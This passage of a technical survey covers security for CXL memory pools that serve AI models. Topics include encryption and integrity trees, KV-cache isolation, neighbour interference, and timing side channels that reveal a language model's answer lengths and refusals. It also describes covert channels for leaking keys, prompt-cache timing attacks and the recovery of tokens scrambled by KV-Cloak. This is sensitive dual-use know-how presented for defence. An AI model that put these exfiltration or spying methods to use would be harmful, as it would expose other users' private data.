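If the hosts encrypt the data, every host that shares it needs the same key, but processors normally keep a separate key for each virtual machine. AES-XTS also uses the host's physical address in its calculation, so two hosts that map the same weights at different addresses would encrypt them differently even with the same key. Hardware memory encryption designed for a single server therefore can't simply be extended to a model shared between hosts.

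Software can avoid this by treating the weights as an encrypted file. *CVM-Store* (2026), a storage system for confidential virtual machines, handles solid-state drives similarly. It encrypts data while copying it to an unprotected buffer, which avoids an extra copy, and checks for tampering when reading the data back. A model owner could do the same with a pool and give the file's key to each approved host.

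Speed is the main obstacle. *LÆGIS* (Yang and Jog, 2026) measured software encryption at 1.3 GB/s on a server with a confidential GPU, because the Linux code used for encryption did not run in parallel. If decryption ran at the same speed, decrypting a 140 GB model would take about 108 seconds, compared with 3 seconds to send it over a 47 GB/s link. Matching the link's speed would take about 36 processor cores, assuming the work divided perfectly among them.

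A shared key also weakens integrity protection, because in most memory protection schemes the key that checks a MAC can also create one. A compromised inference server could therefore alter the weights and compute valid MACs for them. A digital signature avoids this because the owner signs a hash of the model with a private key, and the servers check the signature with a public key that can't create signatures.

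### Codes, counters and trees

To detect changes, a processor can store a MAC with each line of memory. *SeDA* (2025), a design for AI accelerators, describes the usual calculation:

code = MAC(key; data, address, version)

Including the address prevents an attacker from moving a valid line to another address. The version number increases with every write, so an old line doesn't match the current version.

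But if the version number is also in the pool, an attacker can restore the old data, code and version number together, and they will still match each other. The processor therefore needs a trustworthy record of the latest version numbers. It can't store billions of them internally, so it uses a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree.

In an eight-way tree, each node protects eight items below it. Version numbers are at the bottom, and a single root at the top stays inside the processor. When a write changes a line's version from 6 to 7, the processor updates each node on the path from that version up to the root. If an attacker later restores version 6, it no longer matches the node above. Restoring that node too moves the mismatch up a level, and because the attacker can't change the root, a mismatch remains even if every node below the root is restored.

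The difficulty is the size of a pool. For 1 TiB of memory,

lines = 2^40 ÷ 2^6 = 2^34

eight-way tree: 34 ÷ 3 = 11.3, so 12 levels

128-way tree: 34 ÷ 7 = 4.9, so 5 levels

These totals include the root. In the worst case, a read with an eight-way tree needs the data, a line of codes and 11 tree nodes, which makes 13 lines instead of one. On a 47 GB/s link, that leaves 3.6 GB/s for useful data.

The worst case is a program reading scattered addresses when none of the nodes are in the processor's cache. Reading in order adds much less overhead because neighbouring lines share nodes. If the processor fetches each node once, an eight-way tree adds about one seventh to the traffic and the codes add one eighth. A 40 GiB conversation would then load in about 1.16 seconds instead of 0.91.

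A 128-way tree reduces the overhead further, but each node has to hold many small counters. When a counter runs out of values, the processor may have to re-encrypt a whole group of lines.

*MEMORY BUFFER DEVICES WITH MODAL ENCRYPTION*, a patent application, suggests storing authentication codes with the data, in the extra metadata that CXL keeps for each line. If a code used all 32 bits that CXL 3.1 added, a forgery would have about one chance in 4.3 billion of passing. Storing the codes there avoids a separate memory access but doesn't prevent replay, since an attacker can restore the old metadata along with the old data.

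Intel once shipped the full combination in the first version of SGX, its technology for protecting individual programs, but the hash tree covered only 128 MB of memory. *Supporting Intel(r) SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2025) explains that each added level would protect eight times as much memory, but that reading the tree used too much bandwidth. Intel therefore removed the tree for large servers. Encryption now adds only a small delay, but there is no defence against replay.

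### Designs for larger memories

#### Toleo

Toleo (2024) replaces the tree with a small, trusted memory device that stores only version numbers. The device combines memory and logic in one package, so an attacker can't tap the wires between them without destroying the device. In the proposed rack, four hosts use one 168 GB device to protect 28 TB of ordinary and CXL memory.

On a write, the processor gets a new version number from the trusted device, encrypts the data, and computes a code that includes the version. It then stores the ciphertext and code in ordinary memory. On a read, the processor checks the code against the current version, which it usually finds in its own cache. The check fails if an attacker has restored old data.

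Dong and colleagues save space by relying on the fact that programs often write to all the lines in a page at a similar rate. Most 4 KB pages need only 12 bytes, which hold one shared version number and one bit per line to mark recent writes. The trusted device stores only 27 bits of each version number and keeps them secret, so an attacker who replays an old line would have about a one in 134 million chance of matching them.

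The team simulated 12 programs. Encryption and integrity codes slowed them by 18% on average. Protection against replay usually added only 1–2%, but it slowed memcached, a database that keeps its data in memory, by a further 11%. Encryption and codes slowed a Llama 2 program more than is typical because it used so much memory bandwidth, but over 96% of its pages fitted the compact format. The Llama 2 test ran on a simulated processor, so the result doesn't show what would happen with a GPU.

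Toleo's response to a failed check could be a problem in a pool. The processor destroys the protected program's data and shuts down, which prevents an attacker from guessing again. But anyone able to damage a single line could also stop a server this way. The design also assumes that link encryption can pass through switches, which CXL.mem did not allow in 2024. An operator could avoid the switch problem by connecting each host directly to the trusted device.

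#### Secure Scattered Memory

Geng, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Scattered Memory*, replace encryption with secret sharing. The processor splits each 64-byte line into eight pieces and uses them, with a secret check value, as the coefficients of a polynomial:

f(x) = p1 + p2·x + … + p8·x^7 + a·x^8

The scheme calculates the polynomial f(x) at random points and stores the results in different places. (The paper's example gives a polynomial of degree nine, although eight pieces and one check value give degree eight.) With enough results, the processor can recover the polynomial and compare the check value with a copy on the chip to detect tampering. Each write sends new results to new locations, so an attacker gains nothing by restoring old results to their old addresses.

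In simulation, this was 10% slower than AES-XTS, which has no integrity or replay protection. The simulated computer had 32 GB of DDR4 memory and no CXL. The team also used chip-design tools to estimate the circuit's size and power, but did not build a chip.

The main weakness is the table that records the new locations. It is stored in ordinary memory, and Geng and colleagues call it unprotected in one passage and secure in another. An attacker who could restore an old table entry along with the old data might defeat the replay protection. The method also requires up to about 5.5 times as many memory accesses as unprotected memory, so it could be much slower over a CXL link.

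#### Moving and re-encrypting data

Address-based encryption adds work when data moves. A page's address changes when it moves from a pool to a GPU, so the system may need to decrypt the page and encrypt it again. Salus (2024), by Abdullah, Lee and colleagues, addresses security for GPU memory expanded over CXL, judging by its title as cited in *IBEX* (2026). *Next-Gen Computing Systems with Compute Express Link* (2024), a survey, describes Salus as a new security model for memory that the processor and GPU share.

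An operator may also want to change keys while the data stays in the pool. To re-encrypt 256 GiB, the host would have to read and write all of it over the link, which would take about 6 seconds at 47 GB/s in each direction. *Efficient Security Support for CXL Memory through Adaptive Incremental Offloaded (Re-)Encryption* (Li, Zhao and Xu, 2025) proposes offloading this work and doing it gradually. Offloading it to the memory device would save link bandwidth, but the operator would have to trust the device, which would need the keys to decrypt the data and encrypt it again.

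#### More recent work

Some recent designs try to reduce the overhead of the tree. *COSMOS* (Geng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses machine learning to manage the processor's cache of version numbers, because each miss can trigger several memory accesses.

Yang and Jog's LÆGIS instead stores a version counter for each page in the GPU's own memory, which is trusted. In current confidential GPU systems, the processor and GPU keep their encryption counters synchronised by processing pages in the same order, so the processor can't encrypt pages in advance. LÆGIS's per-page counters let it do so without a tree. In a simulation based on measurements from real hardware, programs ran 2.22 times as fast on average as with the existing protection. The design trusts the processor, the GPU and the memory inside the GPU's package.

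| Design | What it trusts | Performance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toleo | Processor and one special memory device | 18% overhead for encryption and codes, usually 1–2% more for freshness | Simulation |
| Secure Scattered Memory | Processor and, in practice, a table in memory | 10% slower than AES-XTS | Simulation and circuit design |
| LÆGIS | Processor, GPU and GPU memory | 2.22 times as fast as existing GPU protection | Simulation based on hardware measurements |

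### What weights and caches need

General-purpose designs keep a version number for every 64-byte line because a program might change any line at any time. AI systems update model state in larger units, so they can often use far fewer version numbers.

#### Weights

A model's weights don't change between releases, so one version number or key per release is enough to detect replay, provided that servers get the current one from a trusted source. Otherwise an attacker could substitute an older model whose signature is still valid. Servers also load weights in order and usually only once, so checking them at loading adds little overhead to running the model.

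*SILK* (2026) notes that checking weights when they are loaded doesn't protect them if an accelerator keeps rereading them from untrusted memory. SILK embeds small checks in the weights' least important bits and compensates for the resulting error. When an accelerator read all the weights of a 0.5-billion-parameter model, these checks added 0.41% to the execution time, compared with 1.95% for conventional codes. The Engram table described earlier would need similar protection, because servers can't recheck the whole table for every token.

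#### Conversation caches and training state

Servers constantly add and replace conversation caches, but they can track each piece of a cache with a single version number. A 16-token piece takes 5 MiB in the Llama example, so 1 TiB holds about 210,000 pieces. At 8 bytes each, the version numbers take 1.7 MB, which fits easily in a host's private memory. Storing a separate 7-byte version number for every 64-byte line would take 112 GiB.

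If several hosts share the caches, they also need to agree on the list. The service's index, which servers already use to find pieces, could provide the current version as well. The operator would then have to protect the index and authenticate its replies. Hosts that encrypt with the same key must also never use the same counter value twice, so giving each host a separate range of values would be safer.

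Versioning can be even simpler for training state. The Adam optimizer updates its averages at every step, so the step number can serve as the version for all of them. MGX, an earlier accelerator design that Dong and colleagues describe, similarly uses predictable access patterns to avoid storing versions in memory. Geng and colleagues object that such methods depend on accelerator or software state that an attacker might compromise.

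Encryption speed matters more for caches than for weights because servers save and reload caches throughout the day. At 1.3 GB/s, decrypting a conversation's 40 GiB cache would take 33 seconds, which would cancel much of the benefit of keeping it. A busy service would need hardware encryption or many processor cores. After a failed check, it could discard and recompute the affected piece instead of shutting down.

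## What can a neighbour in the pool learn or disrupt without access to the data?

Encryption hides what a tenant stores, and access control blocks other tenants from accessing it, but neither hides how busy the tenant is. Hosts in a pool send requests through the same switch, memory controllers and memory chips, so heavy traffic from one host delays the others. A hostile tenant could send heavy traffic to slow its neighbours down, or measure the delays in its own requests to learn what its neighbours are doing.

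Researchers have measured the slowdowns on real CXL hardware, but the leaks are less certain. No published experiment appears to show one tenant spying on another, or two tenants secretly communicating, through the timing of a CXL pool. Dörfling's card, described earlier, could use read times to detect whether data was in a host's caches, but it was a malicious device, not a neighbour. Most evidence on timing leaks comes from ordinary memory, PCIe and links between GPUs.

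### How much one tenant can slow another

All rows of the table but the last come from Guo and colleagues, who measured interference at several points in their switched pool. The last row comes from *CXL-Interference* (Mao, Luo and colleagues, 2024), which studied two servers with one CXL card each.

| Where the traffic meets | Who slows down | Worst effect measured |
|---|---|---|
| The processor's internal path to its CXL port | Programs on the same host | Reads took 13.4 times as long |
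| The host's CXL adapter | Programs on the same host | A program reading one line at a time lost 82.6% of its bandwidth |
| The switch | Programs on different hosts | 64-byte reads took 6.9 times as long, and writes 3.8 times |
| The processor's queue of memory requests | Programs on the same server that use only local memory | They lost 93% of their bandwidth |

The switch mostly serves waiting requests in turn, so a program with more requests waiting gets more bandwidth. Two programs that both read 4 KB blocks got 10.6 GB/s each. When one program read 64-byte lines instead, the one reading 4 KB blocks took nearly 97.8% of the bandwidth. An attacker could take bandwidth from a neighbour this way with ordinary reads of memory it is allowed to use.

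In an AI service, a neighbour's traffic would probably slow small reads the most. Loading a conversation cache is a bulk transfer, which competes well for bandwidth. But the server must first look up the cache's location, which may mean reading only a cache line or two.

Mao and colleagues found that CXL traffic can slow down tenants who don't use CXL at all. CXL requests take longer than local ones, so they stay in the processor's queue longer and leave less room for other programs. The worst case came from writes that bypass the processor's caches, and any program can issue such writes. Ordinary CXL reads also cut local bandwidth, by more than 40% on one server but by at most 20% on the other. Local traffic reduced CXL programs' bandwidth by only about 10%.

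Limiting CXL traffic in software restored local memory to 99% of its normal bandwidth. The limit reduced CXL bandwidth by 5 GB/s, which seems worthwhile on a server shared by several customers.

In *Availability under threat*, Vite Lopez (2024) attempted a denial-of-service attack on a server with a CXL card. Memory use rose from 10% to 74%, but the attack program ran with administrator rights, and Vite Lopez didn't measure whether it slowed any other program. The result is weak evidence of an attack, since an operator could set a quota to stop an ordinary program from filling the memory.

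#### Fair shares

Guo and colleagues built MemChannel, software that divides the bandwidth of a switched pool among programs. It counts how many lines each program fetches from CXL memory and estimates a fair share. If a program wants more than its share, MemChannel lets it run for only part of every 100 microseconds:

running time = 100 µs × fair share ÷ demand

A program that would use 20 GB/s but has a fair share of 5 GB/s runs for 25 microseconds and sleeps for 75.

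Guo and colleagues tested MemChannel on two graph-analysis programs while other traffic saturated the switch. The programs took 7.2 and 4.2 times as long as normal without MemChannel, and 3.1 and 2.1 times as long with it. Interrupting the programs added 1.7% overhead.

MemChannel depends on hosts cooperating. Its code runs inside each program, and the hosts coordinate by writing their traffic totals to a small region of shared memory. An attacker who controlled a host could switch the limiter off, or report an inflated total to make the other hosts reduce their traffic. The attacker could also monitor the other hosts by reading their totals, without timing anything. These attacks are inferences from the design, and Guo and colleagues didn't test them.

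A limit enforced in the switch or memory device would work even against a hostile host. But today's CXL switches are barely programmable, so an operator would depend on whatever controls the manufacturer provides.

### Spying on a language model through memory delays

Several attacks on other hardware use contention to communicate. In *NVBleed* (2025), a receiver times its own copies over NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs, while a sender creates traffic on the same link. *IOTLB-SC* (2022) cites two earlier attacks that used contention on PCIe and required both devices to be behind the same switch. These PCIe attacks are the closest precedents for a switched CXL pool, whose hosts share a switch by design.

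The most relevant experiment for AI used ordinary server memory. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) showed that a tenant on one GPU could learn about a language model running on another GPU in the same server, although the GPUs had no direct link. The attacker had no administrator rights, sent the model no requests, and read only its own memory.

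1. The attacker's GPU repeatedly reads a buffer in the server's memory and times each read.
2. The victim's model begins an answer. Because part of the model is in the server's memory, its GPU keeps writing intermediate results there.
3. The IOMMU has to translate the address of each write. It remembers recent translations, but if the writes cover too many pages, it must look up others in tables stored in the same memory.
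4. The lookups and writes compete with the attacker's reads at the memory controller, so those reads take slightly longer until the answer ends.
5. The attacker estimates the answer's length from the duration of the slowdown, using measurements from an earlier run of the same model.

Song and colleagues found that the number of pages a victim wrote to affected the attacker's read latency more than the amount of traffic did. At a constant 4 GB/s, a victim that kept rewriting a small region had little effect, while one that wrote across a large region added 80 nanoseconds to the attacker's reads. The effect levelled off when the region reached about 24 MiB.

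Turning the IOMMU off made the signal disappear, and turning it back on restored it. This is good evidence that address translation causes the delay, although the team couldn't observe the table lookups directly. Another test confirmed that the traffic collides at the memory controller. A victim using the same controller as the attacker added 336 nanoseconds to each read, while one using a different controller added 0.3.

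#### What the attacker learned

The table reports length results as a rank correlation, where 1 means the attacker put the answers in exactly the right order. For the other results, 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Victim | What the attacker tried to learn | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters | Length of answers, which the researchers had set | 0.95 to 0.998 |
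| A model that chose when to stop | Length of answers | 0.71 to 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Whether the model refused | 0.955 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Whether the model refused | 0.65 and 0.82; a third run failed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Whether the model refused | Chance in one run; two others failed |
| Mistral-7B | Whether the model refused | No signal |
| A 7-billion-parameter model on vLLM and LMCache | Whether the model was generating | 0.495 to 0.497 |

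The headline correlation of 0.99 applies only when the attacker can tell where one answer ends and the next begins. On the three larger models, the attacker could do this in six of nine fresh runs. In the other three, the attacker's normal read time drifted, or the software split one answer into many. Answers less than about a second apart also merged into one. A busy service that handles many users at once would therefore be much harder to spy on than the test system.

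Even in successful runs, the method usually sorted answers into short, medium and long no better than a cruder measure of the victim's activity did. It also needed other traffic to load the server's memory, although the attacker could generate that traffic.

A refusal reveals something more private, because it suggests that the user asked for something prohibited. The attacker can detect refusals only because they tend to be short. Mistral-7B usually answered prohibited requests at full length, so its timing did not reveal which requests were prohibited.

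The same delays could let two programs communicate secretly. For example, malware in a protected environment could use them to send out a key. Song and colleagues transmitted 512 bits at 20 bits per second without an error. At that rate, a 256-bit key would take 13 seconds to send, but a 140 GB model would take nearly 1,800 years.

#### The production system that didn't leak

The null result in the last row matters for CXL because LMCache moves conversation caches between a GPU and other memory, which is also a main use of a pool. Song and colleagues tried to make LMCache leak when used with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, by forcing cache misses, running 48 requests together and shrinking the cache. None of these attempts produced a leak, and the attacker couldn't distinguish cache hits from misses either.

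A likely reason is that LMCache writes in bursts of about 16 milliseconds with pauses between them. In a separate test on the same rented server, the team found no leak below an average of about 2 GB/s. But they got their best results on a different server, so they couldn't establish that the bursts alone explained the difference. The threshold also doesn't apply to every machine, since on the team's workstation the attacker could tell when a small model was active even though it wrote less than 1 GB/s.

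#### Two defences

An operator can almost remove the signal by putting tenants who don't trust each other on separate memory controllers. This limits where jobs can be placed and may slow memory access, though Song and colleagues didn't measure any slowdown.

The other defence is padding, in which the victim always writes across the same large region so that the attacker can't tell activities apart by their size. Even after the attacker retrained on padded traffic, padding to 64 MiB reduced its accuracy from 0.96 to 0.70 in a synthetic test, and padding to 256 MiB reduced it to chance. However, the victim has to keep touching all 256 MiB, and the team didn't measure how much that would slow a real service.

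### Would the attack work on CXL memory?

If two tenants share a server, part of the attack might work unchanged with CXL memory. When the victim's GPU writes to CXL memory instead of local memory, the IOMMU still has to translate the addresses, and its tables normally stay in local memory. A neighbour timing local reads might therefore still detect the table lookups.

Each server's IOMMU reads its own tables, so those lookups wouldn't normally reach the pool. An attacker on another server would see only the delays caused by the data transfers, and only if those transfers pass through the same switch port, memory controller or chips as the attacker's reads.

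Guo and colleagues measured such delays, which can be far larger than Song and colleagues' signal. That signal was only about 6 nanoseconds with a real model on the workstation. Berger and colleagues found that the processor and DRAM, rather than the protocol, account for most of the delay in CXL memory, so contention inside the memory device should matter in a pool too.

The size of a conversation cache might leak through the time it takes to load. In the earlier Llama example, loading the cache for 1,000 tokens occupies a 47 GB/s link for 7 milliseconds, compared with 0.9 seconds for a full-length conversation. An attacker who could measure how long each transfer slowed their own reads could estimate the length of a returning user's conversation.

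The attack would be easiest in a quiet pool with one large transfer at a time. With 16 busy hosts, transfers would overlap, and the attacker might not be able to tell which host or user caused a delay. Testing this requires real CXL hardware, because the usual substitute has an error of at least 27 nanoseconds, several times the 6-nanosecond signal.

Operators could adapt the placement defence by giving tenants who don't trust each other separate memory devices and switch ports. This would reduce the benefit of pooling, since one tenant couldn't borrow free memory from another's device.

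#### Hiding traffic on the link

Someone with a probe on the link has an easier task than a neighbour, because IDE doesn't hide when traffic flows or in which direction.

*ShieldCXL* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes filling gaps in the link's traffic with dummy flits, so that the same number of flits always crosses in each direction. This adds less overhead on CXL because flits have a fixed size and the sender needs dummies only when the link would otherwise be idle. The design also puts the memory card in a sealed case, with sensors that trigger erasure of the card's keys if someone opens the case. The processor encrypts the stored data, and the card's controller checks it for changes.

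In simulation, ShieldCXL was 4.7% slower than unprotected CXL memory. The usual alternative, oblivious RAM, hides access patterns by shuffling data at every access. ShieldCXL performed about nine times as well as a version of oblivious RAM for ordinary memory.

A switched pool would need dummy traffic on every channel, which would use more of the bandwidth that hosts share. ShieldCXL is also designed against people watching the wires, so it might not protect against a neighbour who times their own reads. If dummy flits stop at the memory card's controller, only real requests reach the chips, and the neighbour could still detect them.

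### Timing a shared prompt cache

An ordinary customer may be able to learn what other people have typed without access to the server. When a prompt starts with text already in a shared cache, the service can skip some of the work and reply sooner. The customer sends a guess and measures how long the first word of the reply takes to arrive. A fast reply suggests that somebody recently sent the same text.

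Song and colleagues cite *InputSnatch* (2024) and *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2025) as attacks that recover users' inputs from this kind of timing. They also describe *SpliceLeak* (2026), which targets services that add retrieved documents to a prompt and recovers another user's private input from the wait for the first token.

The timing difference can be obvious for a long prompt, and was more than 11 seconds in Fan and colleagues' CXL test. Guessing an unknown text piece by piece is harder. If the cache stores 16 tokens per piece, the attacker has to guess all 16 correctly to save roughly another 6 milliseconds. Each guess also enters the cache, so repeating the test would give a fast reply whether or not the guess was right. The attack therefore suits predictable text, such as a standard form with one unknown name.

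A CXL pool could make this attack easier. If every server has its own cache, the attacker's guess must reach the server that handled the victim's prompt. If 16 servers share a pool, the guess can go to any of them, because each can find the cached text.

Giving each customer a separate cache would stop leaks between customers, but not between users within the same customer. The extra memory needed depends on how much text customers have in common. In the Llama example, a cached opening of 2,000 tokens takes 625 MiB, so separate copies for 100 customers would take 61 GiB. An operator could avoid most of this duplication by sharing only the cache of its own standing instructions, since a match there reveals nothing about what a user typed.

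### Rowhammer between tenants

Access control limits which addresses a host can use, but it doesn't stop electrical interference between neighbouring rows of a memory chip. If two hosts' blocks are in adjacent rows, one host might use Rowhammer to flip bits in the other's data without addressing it. The GPU experiments described earlier showed that a single flip in the wrong place can ruin a model.

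Bostancı, Canpolat and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Covert and Side Channel Vulnerabilities Introduced by RowHammer Defenses*, explain that an attacker must open a row a certain number of times before the memory controller refreshes its neighbours. For DDR5, each row normally gets a refresh every 32 milliseconds. CXL's extra delay wouldn't prevent this. At the 269 nanoseconds that Meta measured for a read, an attacker making one read at a time could make

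32 ms ÷ 269 ns ≈ 119,000 reads

between refreshes, or about 59,000 for each of two alternating rows. Bostancı and colleagues consider future chips that could fail after 1,024 openings.

The attacker must also make the reads reach the DRAM instead of a cache, and work out which addresses are in neighbouring rows. The device may spread addresses across several modules, which would make the second task harder. The calculation shows only that a CXL link is fast enough, not that an attack would succeed on a particular card.

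#### When the defence leaks

Newer DDR5 chips can count how often each row opens and refresh the adjacent rows before any bits flip. The feature is optional, and older modules, such as those Meta reuses in its CXL cards, may not have it.

The extra refreshes create their own timing channel because they block part of the memory for about 1,400 nanoseconds. In simulations of ordinary DDR5, Bostancı and colleagues used these pauses to send data between two programs at 38.6 kilobits per second with the row-counting defence and 48.6 with an older one. They could also identify which website a browser was loading. The pause is about five times the normal read time of Meta's expander, so a host could probably detect it over CXL as well.

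At the higher rate, leaking a 140 GB model would still take about 267 days, though that rate is roughly 2,400 times Song and colleagues' 20 bits per second.

Refreshing at a fixed rate removes the leak, because the timing no longer depends on what any program does. In the simulation, this reduced performance by 7% for chips that fail after 1,024 openings, and it would reduce performance much more for weaker chips. Randomising the counters slows weaker chips less, but it reduced the channel's capacity by 86% rather than eliminating it.

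An operator could instead give each tenant separate memory modules. Rows in different modules can't disturb each other, and a refresh in one module wouldn't directly block access to another. But the operator would then have to assign memory in whole modules, which are far larger than the 256 MB units that CXL allows.

### When a shared device or switch fails

A pool also concentrates failures. Suppose each memory device has a 2% chance of failing in a year. If 16 hosts have one device each, about one host loses its CXL memory every three years. If they share a single device, it fails about once in 50 years, but all 16 hosts lose their CXL memory when it does. The average loss per host is the same, before counting switch failures.

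Spreading data across devices for speed can make this worse. If an operator divides every model across 12 such devices and keeps no spare copy, the chance of losing part of every model in a year is

1 − 0.98^12 ≈ 21%

The effect of losing the device depends on how each host uses the pooled memory. If Linux treats the pool as ordinary memory, it may have put essential data there, and the server could crash. If only the AI service uses the pool, through a device file, the damage is more likely to stay within that service.

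After a memory failure, recomputing users' caches could overload every server. If 1,000 users returned with prompts as long as those in Fan and colleagues' test, recomputing their caches one at a time would take 3.3 hours of server time, compared with about five minutes to load them from a working pool. To avoid an overload, the operator could admit users gradually.

A device that slows down without failing could also delay traffic to healthy devices. CXL switches have almost no buffers, and a sender must wait when the next component has no room for its request. Guo and colleagues found that requests stuck at the front of a queue delayed those behind them. An operator that monitored only for complete failures might not find the cause of the delay.

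Smaller pools limit how many hosts one failure can affect, but each pool then needs its own spare capacity. A second copy of the weights on another device takes 140 GB for the model used in earlier examples, and protects against the failure of one device but not of a switch that serves both devices. Losing training checkpoints could waste far more work, so they need a copy outside the pool.

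## Which defences fit which AI deployment?

The choice depends mostly on who else can reach the memory and whether the data's owner trusts the operator. A company with a CXL expander in its own server can keep almost any model state there if it secures the server and checks the card. An operator that stores many customers' conversations in a switched pool should encrypt them with a separate key for each customer. Tenants who trust neither one another nor the cloud operator should use today's pools only for data they encrypt and check themselves.

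Much of this protection comes from software, so operators can add it whatever version of CXL their hardware supports.

### Encrypting conversation caches

Before a server writes a cache block to the pool, it can encrypt the block with the customer's key and add an authentication code. Including the block's context in the code stops an attacker from swapping in another valid block:

code = MAC(customer's key; encrypted block, customer, model, position, version)

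The server checks the code before passing the data to the GPU.

Yi, Cheng and colleagues built a system of this kind, VeilKV, described in *When Shuffling Fails* (2026). It ties each private block to its owner, request and key version, and stores only one copy of each opening that customers may share. The team changed identifying fields, altered encrypted bytes and cut blocks short, and VeilKV rejected the result in all 493,640 checks. A production version would still need hardware to protect the keys and a record of key versions that an attacker can't roll back.

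Scrambling the data is faster than encrypting it, but much weaker. KV-Cloak, an earlier defence, mixes a block's numbers using secret transformations and shuffles its rows. A block of 16 tokens has 16!, or about 21 trillion, possible orders. But if an attacker sends one token over and over, all the rows are identical, and shuffling them only changes the position of a marker that KV-Cloak adds, which leaves 16 possible results. The attacker can compare these to work out the secret transformations, which KV-Cloak reuses for other customers.

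Yi and colleagues tested this on 3,000 real prompts and 11 models. They recovered every token in each complete block from the first layer's cache, but not the order of the tokens. A language model then put only 29% of the tokens in the right positions. The attack didn't need the order to identify a secret. Given the surrounding text and 100 possible values, such as passwords or card numbers, it picked the right one 97.5% of the time. The attacker must be able to send prompts and read the protected blocks, which a compromised server on a shared pool could do.

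Separate keys prevent customers from reusing each other's cached text. Serving software usually finds reusable blocks by hashing their tokens, and each hash includes the one before it, as *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains. Adding a customer's secret to the first hash therefore separates everything that follows:

first hash = H(customer's secret, first tokens)

next hash = H(previous hash, next tokens)

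Keeping each customer's KV-cache entries separate also stops customers from inferring one another's prompts from response times, but it can substantially reduce throughput. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a system that shares only entries it classifies as non-private, which achieved up to 2.66 times the throughput of stricter isolation methods.

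Encryption in the pool no longer protects a block once the server has decrypted it. *BlockJack* (2026) considers faults in the table that records which physical block holds each part of a conversation. After the server has checked the codes, a wrong entry could still direct one customer's request to another customer's decrypted block.

### Checking weights against signed hashes

A model's developer can publish a signed list of hashes, one for each file. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a format for such lists in which one signature covers a model's weights, configuration files and other parts. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes software that creates and checks these signatures and records each one in a public log, so the developer can notice if an insider signs an unauthorised model in its name.

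A matching hash proves only that the data was correct when the server read it. For example:

1. At 9:00, a server hashes the weights in a shared pool and finds that they match the signed list.
2. At 9:05, an attacker on another host flips one bit, changing a weight from 0.01 to 655.
3. At 9:10, the server reads that weight from the pool again and uses 655.

The signature covers the list of hashes, not the pool, so it remains valid even if an attacker changes the weights in the pool. To detect such a change, the server should copy the weights to private memory, hash the copy, and load the model from it. If the server hashes the weights in the pool and then reads them again to load the model, an attacker can change them between the two reads. When a GPU copies weights directly from the pool, the GPU has to hash them after the copy arrives.

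Data that servers keep reading from the pool, such as an Engram table, needs repeated checks. With hourly checks, tampering at a random time would go unnoticed for 30 minutes on average. At the 5,614 tokens per second that Ma and colleagues measured, the model would produce about 10 million tokens in that time. An attacker who knew the schedule could restore the original data before each check, so the operator should vary the timing.

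If 16 servers each checked a 140 GB model hourly over one shared link, they would occupy the link about 1.3% of the time. One server could check the model for all of them, but a malicious device could return correct data to that server and altered data to the others.

### Limiting what the pool holds

Encryption keys, version numbers and the index of cached blocks are small and belong in local memory. An operator could also keep its most sensitive conversations there. *Here is a GIFT* (2026) does this for caches that no longer fit on the GPU, placing them in protected memory that the serving software can't access, because encrypting them would add too much overhead. But Meta's standard 768 GB of local memory would hold only about 17 full-length Llama conversations, even with nothing else in it. Keeping data there also doesn't protect it from an attacker who controls the server.

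Giving each tenant a separate device removes several risks, including Rowhammer between tenants, but it wastes memory. Ten tenants who need 100 GB each would require ten 256 GB cards, while a pool could serve them with four. Tenants could still affect one another through a shared switch, and one compromised fabric manager could reassign all the cards. Older devices may not keep hosts apart, either. CXL 2.0 formally allows only separate portions for each host, but *Aquifer* notes that some real devices let several hosts use the same region.

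Serving software has to erase memory before reusing it, and memory also has to be erased when it moves between hosts. Serving programs typically reserve one large buffer and keep reusing its blocks, as *KVGuard* (2026) explains for GPU memory. If a program manages pooled memory the same way, the operating system cannot clear a block between customers. Overwriting a 5 MiB block takes about 0.1 milliseconds at 47 GB/s. A device that stores data on solid-state drives may still hold the old version elsewhere after an overwrite, so destroying the customer's encryption key is a useful second step.

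### What it costs to encrypt 40 GiB

A full-length conversation in the Llama example takes 40 GiB, or 42.9 GB. Biggers (2024), in *crypto*, a message about faster AES-GCM encryption for Linux, reports 13,139 MB/s for 16 KB messages. The times are therefore

encryption: 42.9 GB ÷ 13.1 GB/s ≈ 3.3 seconds

transfer: 42.9 GB ÷ 47 GB/s ≈ 0.9 seconds

Four encryption jobs at that speed could keep up with the link if they ran in parallel without slowing each other down. With smaller messages of 512 bytes, Biggers's figure falls to 6,949 MB/s, which raises the time to 6.2 seconds.

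A GPU can do the calculation faster. In *A High-Throughput AES-GCM Implementation on GPUs for Secure, Policy-Based Access* (2026), a study of encrypted telescope images, an H100 decrypted and checked a file of about 600 MB in 0.026 seconds. At that rate, 40 GiB would take 1.9 seconds. But the whole job for that file took 1.34 seconds, mostly because of disk access and other overhead.

Existing software for conversation caches is much slower. VeilKV took 494 milliseconds to recover caches for prompts of 512 to 767 tokens. The model was Llama-3.1-8B with 4-byte values, so each token took 256 KiB and the largest cache was about 201 MB:

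201 MB ÷ 0.494 seconds ≈ 0.41 GB/s

At that rate, 40 GiB would take about 105 seconds. VeilKV is a prototype that moves data between the GPU and the processor for encryption, so the rate isn't a fundamental limit. But an operator should measure its own system before assuming that encryption will run as fast as the processor's AES instructions.

### Which defence stops which attacker

The table shows what each defence prevents or detects. A dash means the defence offers little direct help. The entries for encryption assume that the attacker doesn't have the key.

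| Defence | Another program on the host | Another host | Fabric manager or operator | Malicious device | Physical access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page tables and file permissions | Reading, changes | – | – | – | – |
| Decoder and switch tables, with pooling | – | Reading, changes | – | – | – |
| Separate device for each tenant | – | Rowhammer, some delays and timing leaks | – | – | – |
| Device attestation | – | – | Unapproved firmware | Fakes, unapproved firmware | Swapped devices |
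| Link encryption (IDE) | – | – | – | – | Reading and changes on the link |
| TSP, with a direct connection | Reading, changes | Depends on the device's tables | Reading and changes by host software | – | Link attacks, through IDE |
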